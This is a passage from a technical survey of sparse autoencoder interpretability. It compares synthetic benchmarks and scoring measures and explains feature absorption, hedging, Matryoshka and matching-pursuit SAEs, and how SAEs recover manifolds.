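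Firing needs scores of its own. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires on 120 samples, 90 of them correctly. Precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, is 0.75. Recall, the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches, is 0.90. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

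SynthSAEBench pairs each latent with the feature closest to its decoder direction, calculates the latent's F1 score for detecting that feature, and averages the scores over all latents. Accuracy would be a poor measure for rare features. If a feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, a latent with an F1 of 0.82 could have an accuracy of 99.6 percent, but a latent that never fired would still reach 99 percent.

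### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds for each setting. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller adjusted the penalty during training to reach the intended L0, which let them compare all five types at equal sparsity.

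The Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an F1 of up to about 0.88 and an MCC of up to 0.78, despite poor explained variance. An MCC of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between a latent and its feature. This is much closer than a random direction in this space, which has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest true feature, but still far from recovering the feature. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost identically at L0 values of 20 and 25. For all SAE types, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

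Supervised probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, and missing information does not explain the SAEs' lower score. Unlike the SAEs, the probes were trained with labels.

Matching pursuit had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. It solved the three-direction example because every feature there had a latent. In SynthSAEBench, about nine of the 34 features active on an average sample have no latent. After the SAE subtracts the other features, these remain in the residual, and the next step picks whichever latent overlaps with them most.

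By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 1.7 percent of the residual's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5 percent in 256. Every such step improves the reconstruction and adds a false firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, and their results fit this account. As the number of dimensions fell and overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, while the other types explained less. Matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

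### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

The SAEs in SynthSAEBench cannot recover every feature, because they have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs without this limit. Its synthetic data had 3,200 features, each with a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each feature fired independently with probability 0.00625, so 20 were active on an average sample. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

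BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves training less room to settle on other solutions. The TopK SAE succeeded even though its limit did not match the data exactly, since the true number of active features varies by four or five around its average.

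An explained variance of 0.67 is easy to reach in this setting without finding any features. The best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12 percent of its squared length. Twenty such steps would remove roughly 90 percent. An encoder that works in a single pass chooses directions less efficiently, but it needs to remove only 67 percent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that, with 256 features and unfavourable settings, SAEs also reached a very low reconstruction error while only a small minority of features had a dedicated latent.

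In a second version of the experiment, Korznikov and colleagues varied the features' firing probabilities from about three in a million to six in a hundred. TopK now recovered 43 percent of the features and the other SAE types 7 to 9 percent, with explained variance of about 0.71. The SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. Under this distribution of firing rates, the most frequent 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of all firings, and the most frequent 43 percent for about 99 percent. Weighting features by how often they fire, instead of equally, therefore makes TopK's result look close to a success rather than a failure.

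### Why the percentages do not compare

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in 16 further settings, each combining one of four feature counts with one of four degrees of imbalance in firing rates. Existing SAE types generally recovered features well when there were fewer of them and they fired at even rates, but recovery fell sharply as the number of features or the imbalance increased. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity may explain why some earlier synthetic studies reported success and others failure.

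The table compares the three sets of experiments. Interference is the typical reading along an absent feature's direction, divided by the typical strength of a present feature. The interference values are approximate and follow from the other settings.

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 768 |
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 | 3,072 to 12,288 |
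| Active per sample | 34 | 20 | 60 |
| Interference | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dependence between features | correlations and trees | none | none |
| Score for directions | average cosine, one-to-one | share with a cosine above 0.8 | average cosine, one-to-one |

The share of cosines above a threshold and the average cosine can differ widely for the same SAE. If every latent had a cosine of 0.78 with its feature, the MCC would be 0.78 but the share above 0.8 would be zero. Chance levels also differ between the experiments, since a random direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with the nearest feature in the 100-dimensional experiment and about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

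Even the ranking of SAE types changes between experiments. In the constant-rate experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered nearly all the features at 32 per dimension. In the tests of Choi and colleagues, which also used equal firing rates, TopK had an average cosine of 0.98 with four features per dimension but only 0.23 with twelve, where an L1 SAE reached 0.78. The number of features per dimension therefore doesn't by itself determine how hard the features are to recover.

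Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench. TopK again came first. Matryoshka had the lowest similarity to the true features, although it had been the best type in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which did not include plain TopK. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the training or the scoring. The auxiliary loss is one possible cause, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had many nearly dead latents at low L0, and that giving each nested group its own auxiliary loss reduced the problem. Rankings of SAE types therefore partly reflect how well each team trained them.

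Papers also use the abbreviation "MCC" for different measures. Choi and colleagues use it for the average correlation between true and learned strengths, which measures firing. In SynthSAEBench, MCC measures directions and corresponds to Choi and colleagues' decoder cosine similarity.

### Finding a direction and finding when it fires

An SAE can recover every feature's direction without detecting when each feature is active. The simplest example is a perfect SAE whose decoder directions have been permuted among its latents. Every true direction is still present, so the MCC remains 1. But each latent now fires for one feature and has the decoder direction of another, so F1 drops sharply when each latent is scored on the feature its direction matches. Chanin used an SAE with a shuffled decoder as a control in the 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks.

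In ordinary training, errors in how features fire usually come from the encoder. Choi and colleagues trained an L1 SAE on 3,072 equally frequent features. Its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.983 with the true ones, but the correlation between true and learned strengths was only 0.833. They then kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder's single pass with a search for the best strengths for each sample. This raised the correlation to 0.975 and explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89.

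Because of interference, an encoder that makes a single pass can misjudge which features are active even when it reads along the true directions. In the constant-rate experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, such an encoder would give readings of about 0.5 above or below zero for absent features and near 1 for present ones. With 3,180 absent features, some of their readings would exceed those of present features. By a rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 largest readings would belong to active features. TopK could thus find 99.9 percent of the directions in a setting where a one-pass encoder would misjudge most of the firings. Shi and colleagues show more generally that a linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features, whereas a search for the sparsest explanation needs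 a number proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor.

Choi and colleagues based their own method on such a search. For each sample, it repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error and then shrinks them toward zero, so most become zero. It then refits the remaining strengths without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage seen in the L1 example. After that, it updates the decoder, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in almost the same direction. The method recovered directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

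This appears to contradict the matching pursuit results, from which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that more flexible encoding can easily overfit. The results probably differ because Choi and colleagues' dictionaries had enough latents for every feature, so the correct latents could account for the whole activation vector. When thousands of features lack a latent, a better search also becomes better at approximating those features with the wrong latents. Nor can better latent strengths make up for a bad decoder. With 12,288 features, the L1 SAE's average cosine was 0.37, and searching for the best strengths raised their correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

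An SAE can detect accurately when features fire and still learn inaccurate directions for them. The AI agent in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, equal to the supervised probes, but raised the MCC only from 0.78 to 0.84. To find the limit, the post also tested a decoder with 4,096 latents trained on the true firings and strengths, which reached an MCC of only about 0.87. At this width, the directions are imperfect even when the firing is perfect, because the decoder mixes in features that have no latent of their own, which researchers call hedging.

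In a comment on the post, Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than that of the probes, using a method that runs after the encoder. For each active latent, the method calculates how strong the latent would be if the others had already accounted for their share of the activation vector, and switches it off if this value is too low. This removes false firings caused by overlap without changing any direction.

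When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, MCC improved for every type of SAE and F1 fell. They explain that high variance makes a direction stand out but makes weak firings hard to distinguish from interference.

A causal test on a much smaller scale shows that a latent can closely match a feature by cosine similarity yet fail to detect it. The experimenter trained SAEs on a copy of Elhage and colleagues' toy model and then switched on one feature at a time. In a deliberately weak SAE, 22 features had a matching latent by cosine similarity, but 17 of those latents, including one with a cosine of 0.92, never fired when their feature was present alone. In the best SAE, two of 22 never fired. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent's decoder can learn a feature's direction even if its encoder doesn't learn to respond to that feature. Intervening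 on such a latent would still push the network along the feature's direction, but the latent's activity would not indicate whether the feature was present.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* proves that recovering a feature's direction does not in general imply recovering when the feature is active, or the reverse. The two coincide only under particular conditions, such as when a single feature dominates the inputs on which a latent fires. An encoder with one linear map and a ReLU may also be unable to represent the ideal rule for when a latent should fire.

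Theorists disagree about whether these failures come from training or from the loss itself. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives conditions for recovery and finds that the correct features have the lowest possible loss, while failures occur when training gets stuck in local minima. If so, better optimization would help. But *Feature Recovery* traces several failures to the loss, which can favour directions that are useful for reconstruction but match no feature. The earlier example of two features that often occur together supports this view. The blended latent had a lower loss than the true description, so better optimization would make that SAE worse. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) partly reconciles these views by proving recovery when features are extremely sparse and showing that it fails under general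 sparsity. When features are rare enough, two of them seldom occur together, so blending them lowers the loss very little.

### Scores that need no ground truth

Researchers cannot calculate MCC or F1 on a language model, so they rely on substitutes. Chanin tested three of them on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven levels of L0. The audit also included an oracle, an artificial SAE that contains the first 4,096 true directions and returns their exact strengths. A useful substitute should rank SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does. MCC and F1 sometimes rank SAEs differently, because F1 usually peaks at a particular L0 and then falls, while MCC stays high.

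Sparse probing picks the few latents most useful for predicting a concept and measures how accurately a classifier can predict it from them. It did best of the three. For concepts that combined features inside and outside the SAE's range, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.82 with MCC when the classifier used 16 latents. But for single features, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't penalize a latent that fires too often, because the classifier can set its own threshold.

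Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important for one concept and tests whether this degrades the probe for that concept more than probes for related concepts. At the standard setting of ten latents, its rank correlation with MCC was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on two concepts that always occur together, then tests whether switching off one concept's latents removes the bias. Its correlation with MCC was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten latents, the perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

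Chanin found related problems on a real language model, Gemma-2-2b. With 500 latents switched off, the scores for both perturbation and correlation removal fell as SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. When the perturbation test was repeated on the same SAE with 50 latents switched off and different random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 23 percent of their average. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even this did not reliably separate variants of the same SAE type.

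Agreement between training runs is another substitute, and researchers can measure it on any network. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs from different random seeds and compared their agreement with how well they recovered the true features. Across their synthetic settings, the correlation was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. Their method also gave more consistent results than existing SAEs on four vision and language models. High agreement makes it less likely that a latent is an accident of one training run, but it can't rule out an error that lowers the loss, because separate runs could then learn the same blended direction.

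## Testing whether hierarchies are recovered

In a feature hierarchy, one feature occurs only together with a more general one. An SAE can then lower its loss by learning the wrong pair of latents, because fewer latents need to be active. This error is well understood, and it occurs even when the true directions are perpendicular and every feature could have its own latent.

### How sparsity leads to absorption

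Suppose a parent feature fires on 30 percent of inputs and its child fires on 10 percent, only when the parent does. Each has strength 1 when it fires. The parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1), so the activation vector is (1, 0) on 20 percent of inputs, (1, 1) on 10 percent and (0, 0) on the rest.

With one latent for each feature, an average of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 latents are active per input. If the child's latent instead writes (1, 1) and the parent's latent reads along (1, −1), the parent's latent is 1 on (1, 0) but 0 on (1, 1), where the child's latent reconstructs the whole vector alone. The average falls to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the reconstruction is still exact. Latents for "parent without child" and "parent with child" therefore do better on a sparsity objective than latents for the two true features. Researchers call this absorption, because the child's latent has absorbed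 the parent's direction.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that the loss falls steadily on the way to this solution. Let δ be the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent carries. The parent's latent reads along (1, −δ) and the child's latent writes (δ, 1), which gives an exact reconstruction for every δ from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the latent values are 1 − δ and 1, so the average L1 penalty is proportional to

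$$0.2 + 0.1\,(2 - \delta) = 0.4 - 0.1\,\delta$$

Each small step toward absorption lowers the penalty, although the number of active latents drops only when δ reaches 1. The proof does not fix the lengths of the decoder directions. If they must have length 1, the child's latent must have a value of 1.41 to rebuild (1, 1), and the penalty for full absorption is 0.34, which is still less than 0.4.

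### Planted hierarchies with a latent for every feature

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The team then made one of the rarer features fire only alongside the common one, without changing its overall rate. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever that rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent output the sum of both directions. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

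Absorption becomes partial when the parent's strength varies, because a single latent can't represent two strengths that change separately. In a version where it varied, the parent's latent had a value of 1.00 when the parent was present alone at strength 1. With the child also present, the latent fired weakly as a correction, at 0.22, when the parent's strength was 1, and didn't fire when it was 0.75.

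A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, also absorbed the parent in a test with twelve features. The parent fired on 40 percent of inputs, the child on 60 percent of those, and ten independent features on 15 percent each. An average of 2.14 features were therefore active per input, but the SAE could use only two latents per input, too few to give every active feature its own latent. Absorption lowers the number needed to 1.9. This result alone does not show that a BatchTopK SAE would absorb the parent if it could use enough latents, but Costa and colleagues later found absorption when the limit matched the true average number of active features.

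### Splitting and hedging

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as dividing the broad latent's inputs among narrower latents that hardly overlap. In absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some examples of its concept.

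Absorption can end in splitting. If the parent in the example always came with one of three children, each on 10 percent of inputs, separate latents for the parent and children would average 0.6 active latents per input. Three child latents that each included the parent's direction would average 0.3, and the parent's own latent would never fire. Chanin and colleagues found a mild case of splitting in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, which had one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". They don't consider this a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify.

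Hedging, the mixing of features when an SAE has too few latents, has a different cause. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace it to the reconstruction loss. Suppose the SAE in the example has only one latent, with the same direction for its encoder and decoder. If that direction is the parent's, the SAE does not reconstruct the child at all, and the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the direction to (0.92, 0.38) lowers the error to 0.059, so the best single latent mixes the parent and child.

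| | Parent's latent reads | Parent's latent writes | Child's latent writes | Gets worse as the SAE gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | parent | parent | child | |
| Absorption | parent minus child | parent | parent plus child | wider |
| Splitting | no such latent | no such latent | parent plus child | wider |
| Hedging | parent plus some child | parent plus some child | no such latent | narrower |

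The word "absorption" also has a second use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to a parent and several children that collapse into one shared direction, so that the specific features disappear. With *k* children active and a penalty λ for each active latent, they find that the shared direction is cheaper than separate child latents when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

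where α is the size of each child's own part. The formula balances two costs: dropping *k* such parts adds a squared error of α²*k* and saves *k* − 1 active latents. In their synthetic tests, the transition came within 15 percent of this value in all 30 settings. With one active child the threshold is infinite, so this collapse can't happen in a tree whose siblings exclude one another. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe needs only one child, and any positive penalty favours it.

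### Hierarchy or mere correlation

Hedging isn't evidence that two features form a hierarchy, because ordinary correlation also produces it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the second feature fired on 20 percent of the inputs that had the first and never without it, the latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. The latent also mixed the features when the second fired on 10 percent of the inputs without the first, so that the two were correlated but not hierarchical. When the second feature was more likely to fire without the first than with it, the latent had a negative component along the second.

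Raising the L1 sparsity coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing for positively correlated features, because a blended latent also fires on inputs where only the second feature is present. A strict hierarchy has no such inputs, so the higher penalty did not affect its mixing. The higher penalty also had no effect on the mixing of negatively correlated features.

Giving the SAE a second latent is a clearer test. With two latents, SAEs recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated features perfectly, whereas a hierarchy causes absorption at that width. Absorption also makes the encoder and decoder differ, while hedging changes both in the same way. Under absorption, the parent latent's encoder direction is "parent minus child", but its decoder direction is just "parent".

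Absorption can also be partial, however. Chanin and colleagues made a child feature fire with its parent 95 percent of the time and alone the other 5 percent. When both features were present, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1, and the child's latent carried a little of the parent's direction. Full absorption would have caused an error each time the child fired alone, so training produced only partial absorption. Weak absorption can therefore come from a strong correlation that falls just short of a strict hierarchy.

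Overlapping directions can also make a latent's encoder weights differ from its decoder weights. For features along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the encoder row that reads the first without interference is (1, −0.58), which includes a negative multiple of the second feature's direction. This latent still fires at full strength when both features are present, whereas an absorbed parent's latent does not. A researcher therefore has to check when the latent fires as well as compare its encoder and decoder weights.

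Absorption also undermines a common way to find hierarchies among latents, which is to look for a latent that fires only when another does. After full absorption, the parent's and child's latents never fire together, so this search misses the pair. It can also return false pairs, since a latent that fires on almost every input would count as a parent of nearly all the others. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, which links parent and child through what they reconstruct, and reports that SAEs trained with both conditions learn many more parent-child pairs than existing types of SAE.

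### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B by having it name the first letter of a word, a task with known correct answers. They trained a linear probe for each letter and found the SAE latents that matched it best. In one SAE at layer 3, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead.

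The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the team removed the probe's direction from the latent beforehand, switching the latent off had little effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information that this latent had absorbed.

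To measure how common this is, they counted words that the probe classified correctly but all the main latents for the letter missed. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

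Hedging is harder to detect in a real model because nobody knows which features lack a latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to trained SAEs for the same model and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, they should lose those parts. The team measured this change in the decoder, where absorption leaves the parent's latent unchanged, and subtracted the change expected from random directions. Hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but there was still some in SAEs with 65,536.

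In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. These latents look like a parent and child, but two correlated features could have produced the same change.

### The Matryoshka tree

Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption because their early latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones. In the example with one parent and one child, suppose the parent's latent is the only one in the first group. If it fails to fire when the child is present, the first group returns (0, 0) for (1, 1), a squared error of 2 on 10 percent of inputs, or 0.2 on average. A latent that represents the parent correctly has an average error of 0.1. But a latent with the blended direction (0.92, 0.38) has an average error of only 0.059, so the same objective also encourages hedging.

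Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested the design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), using a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, with an average of 1.23 active at once. They trained an ordinary L1 SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, for 40,000 steps. In the ordinary SAE, the latents for parent features did not fire when their child features were present. The Matryoshka SAE kept those latents active and recovered the true directions with only small overlaps.

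Matryoshka SAEs kept this advantage on Gemma-2-2B. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. They explained 70 and 72 percent of the variance, respectively. On a model trained to play chess, where the true state of the board is known, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than the other types. The benefit may therefore depend on the features being tested.

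Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner group's loss a smaller weight. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents, but they had started the SAE at the correct solution. When the children fired on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best setting, the parent's latent still hedged slightly toward the most common child, and there was still slight absorption for the rarest child.

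### Matching pursuit on small and large trees

Costa and colleagues, in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, reused the tree of Bussmann and colleagues to test matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time. Their version had 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Exactly one parent fired on each input, and a child also fired on 36 percent of inputs. Firing strengths had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. All feature directions were perpendicular at first, and the team then tilted features at the same level toward one another, to cosines of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

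When the feature directions were perpendicular, the L1 and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs failed in two of the four runs shown, and in the other two they gave sibling features negative cosines that the true features did not have. Matching pursuit recovered every direction and strength exactly, both in this case and at a cosine of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only partly. At 0.9 all four types did poorly, but matching pursuit still separated the levels of the hierarchy.

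Hedging would explain the negative cosines. If the parent's latent contains a tenth of each child, each child's latent must subtract the parts that belong to its siblings, so the three children's latents have cosines of about −0.2 with one another. A researcher who found such cosines among a language model's latents could mistake them for the model's own geometry.

Matching pursuit's step-by-step encoder may explain less of its success than it seems to. The other SAEs had to reach an L0 of 1.36, while matching pursuit had no sparsity target and continued until little of the input remained or its choice of latents stopped changing. It therefore had little to gain from absorption. Absorption could also add steps, because the strengths varied. The correct pair of latents rebuilds any mixture of parent and child in two steps, but a latent that combines them in a fixed ratio usually leaves a remainder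 that takes several more steps to remove.

Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on four vision and vision-language models, with 25 latents per dimension. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance than the other types at equal sparsity. On CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space, the other SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and text, while many matching pursuit latents responded to both. Matching pursuit latents active on the same input also overlapped less than those in the other SAEs, which the team connects to hierarchy. But each step of matching pursuit leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent just used, so the method tends to select latents with little overlap. These measurements don't involve comparing latents with a known parent and child.

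Chanin and Garriga-Alonso came to the opposite conclusion on SynthSAEBench, where matching pursuit reconstructed best but produced poor latents. The tests differ in several ways.

| | Costa and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 20 | 768 |
| True features | 20 | 16,384 |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 1/4 |
| Features active per input | 1 or 2 | about 34 |
| Overlap between directions | none, or only within a level | random, between all features |
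| When matching pursuit stops | when little remains or its choices settle | after a fixed number of steps |

The depth of the tree does not explain the disagreement, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the same result when they repeated their comparison with two children per parent and six levels below the root. Either the overlap or the missing latents could be the cause. Choi and colleagues' success with a different search method suggests it is the latents, but their data had no hierarchy. Training matching pursuit on the large tree with 16,384 latents, and on the small tree with five, would help separate the two possible causes.

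The large test is probably the better guide to language models, because SAEs trained on them are also likely to have too few latents. The small test shows that matching pursuit can recover a hierarchy when nothing else interferes.

### Absorption as evidence of hierarchy in a real model

Finding absorption in a language model shows that one feature almost always comes with another, but reveals little about how the model arranges them. "Short" starts with "s" because of its spelling, so an SAE can absorb the letter feature into the word's latent whenever the model represents both. In the toy experiments, the parent and child features had unrelated directions and formed a hierarchy only through their pattern of firing. A linear code with nested firing therefore predicts absorption just as strongly as a code with a special geometry for trees. Absorption is evidence against a model in which all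 features fire independently.

Both pairs of latents reconstruct the toy example's activations exactly, so the activations alone do not determine which pair is correct. The builder knows which is correct because they chose the features. In Gemma-2-2B, the evidence for a single "starts with S" feature comes from the probe and from the experiment that removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent. Without such evidence, a latent for "words starting with *s* except *short*" could be an accurate description of what the model represents.

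A low absorption rate is not evidence against hierarchy either. Matryoshka training can suppress absorption even when the model's features are nested, and a narrow SAE may have no latent for the child. The published rates also come from first letters, where researchers knew the hierarchy in advance, so a rate of 0.49 describes the SAE, not how much of the model is hierarchical. To test for the geometry that Park and colleagues predict, a researcher has to measure labeled parents and children directly in the activations and compare the result with shuffled data, because shuffled data can also produce perpendicular directions.

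## Testing whether manifolds are recovered

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one direction, so no single latent can represent a curve such as a circle, but a group of latents can reconstruct it. A recovery test for manifolds therefore has to compare each true shape with a group of latents, which can divide the shape in more than one way.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the flat space that contains the manifold and rebuilds every point on it. In tiling, each latent responds to one small region, so moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next on. Bhalla and colleagues call this clean form of tiling "shattering". In dilution, several latents fire at every point, neighbouring points share some of them, and the manifold as a whole uses far more latents than its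 space has dimensions.

Four latents along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) capture a circle of radius 1, reconstructing every point exactly with at most two active latents. For the point at 30 degrees, (0.87, 0.5), the first latent has a value of 0.87, the second 0.5, and the other two are off.

Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart can tile the same circle, with only the nearest one active. A point at an angle φ from that latent's direction has a squared error of sin²φ. With *n* evenly spaced latents, the mean squared error is

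$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

or about 2.3 percent of the circle's variance for twelve latents.

The sparsity penalty determines which solution has the lower loss. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, the total is 2λ for capture and 0.023 + λ for tiling, so tiling has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.023. In a TopK SAE, the limit on active latents has the same effect. The SAE can capture the circle if the limit leaves two latents for it, but has to tile it if only one is left.

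An L1 penalty favours narrow latents even more, because their values add up to less.

| Solution for the circle | Latents | Active at one point | Mean squared error | Mean sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four latents, capture | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Twelve latents, nearest one active | 12 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.99 |
| Twelve latents, nearest two active | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1.02 |

The last solution is as accurate as capture but has a smaller L1 penalty. An L1 SAE with spare latents therefore has a lower loss with twelve overlapping latents than with four, however weak the penalty is.

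Bhalla and colleagues define capture more strictly than this example does. They allow only as many latents as the manifold's space has dimensions, which is two for a circle. But latents in a standard SAE can't be negative, so two of them can reach only the wedge between their directions. A circle centred on the origin needs at least three, so a standard SAE can't capture it under the strict definition.

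### A theorem about capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from good reconstruction under certain conditions. Let the manifold lie in a flat space of *k* dimensions, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions *wⱼ*. The theorem has three conditions:

- Some group *S*\* of exactly *k* decoder directions spans the manifold's space.
- The directions overlap little: μ < 1/(2*k* − 1).
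- The SAE's reconstruction error is at most ε at every point *a* of the manifold.

An idealized encoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to ε:

$$\Big\| a - \sum_{j \in S^*} z_j\, w_j \Big\| \le C\,\varepsilon$$

The constant *C* depends only on μ and *k*, and it grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2*k* − 1).

The proof compares an exact description of a point, which uses only the directions in *S*\*, with the SAE's own description, which is accurate to within ε. The two therefore differ by a vector no longer than ε. When the directions overlap little, large differences in their strengths can't cancel to such a short vector, so the latents outside *S*\* must have small values. Removing them changes the reconstruction only slightly.

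The idealized encoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all the strengths after each pick. It uses the trained SAE's decoder and allows negative strengths. However, a trained SAE computes its latents in a single pass and may choose different ones. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

The conditions are also demanding. For a circle, the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/3. By a rough calculation, the closest pair among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions already has a cosine of nearly 0.4. Neighbours among the twelve tiling latents have a cosine of 0.87, so the theorem excludes tiling by assumption. It establishes that an SAE will use the right directions if it has them and they overlap little, but not that training finds such directions.

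The theorem also covers only one manifold at a time, whereas an activation vector may be a sum of several. If four manifolds with ten dimensions in total are active, the same condition requires every cosine to be below 1/19, or about 0.05, but no set of 512 directions in 128 dimensions can have all its cosines below 0.077. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so capture might still occur, though the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

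### A benchmark with 48 manifolds

To find out what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built a generator that adds up points from known manifolds. It has eight types of shape, each in six variants that differ in size or proportions, for a total of 48 manifolds.

| Shape | Numbers that fix a point | Dimensions of its space |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
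| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 |
| Torus | 2 | 4 |

The program centres the shapes and rescales them to the same average size. Without the rescaling, large shapes such as the Swiss roll would dominate the reconstruction loss, and the SAE could treat a small circle as noise. The program then places each shape in a random orientation in 128-dimensional space. Every sample is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

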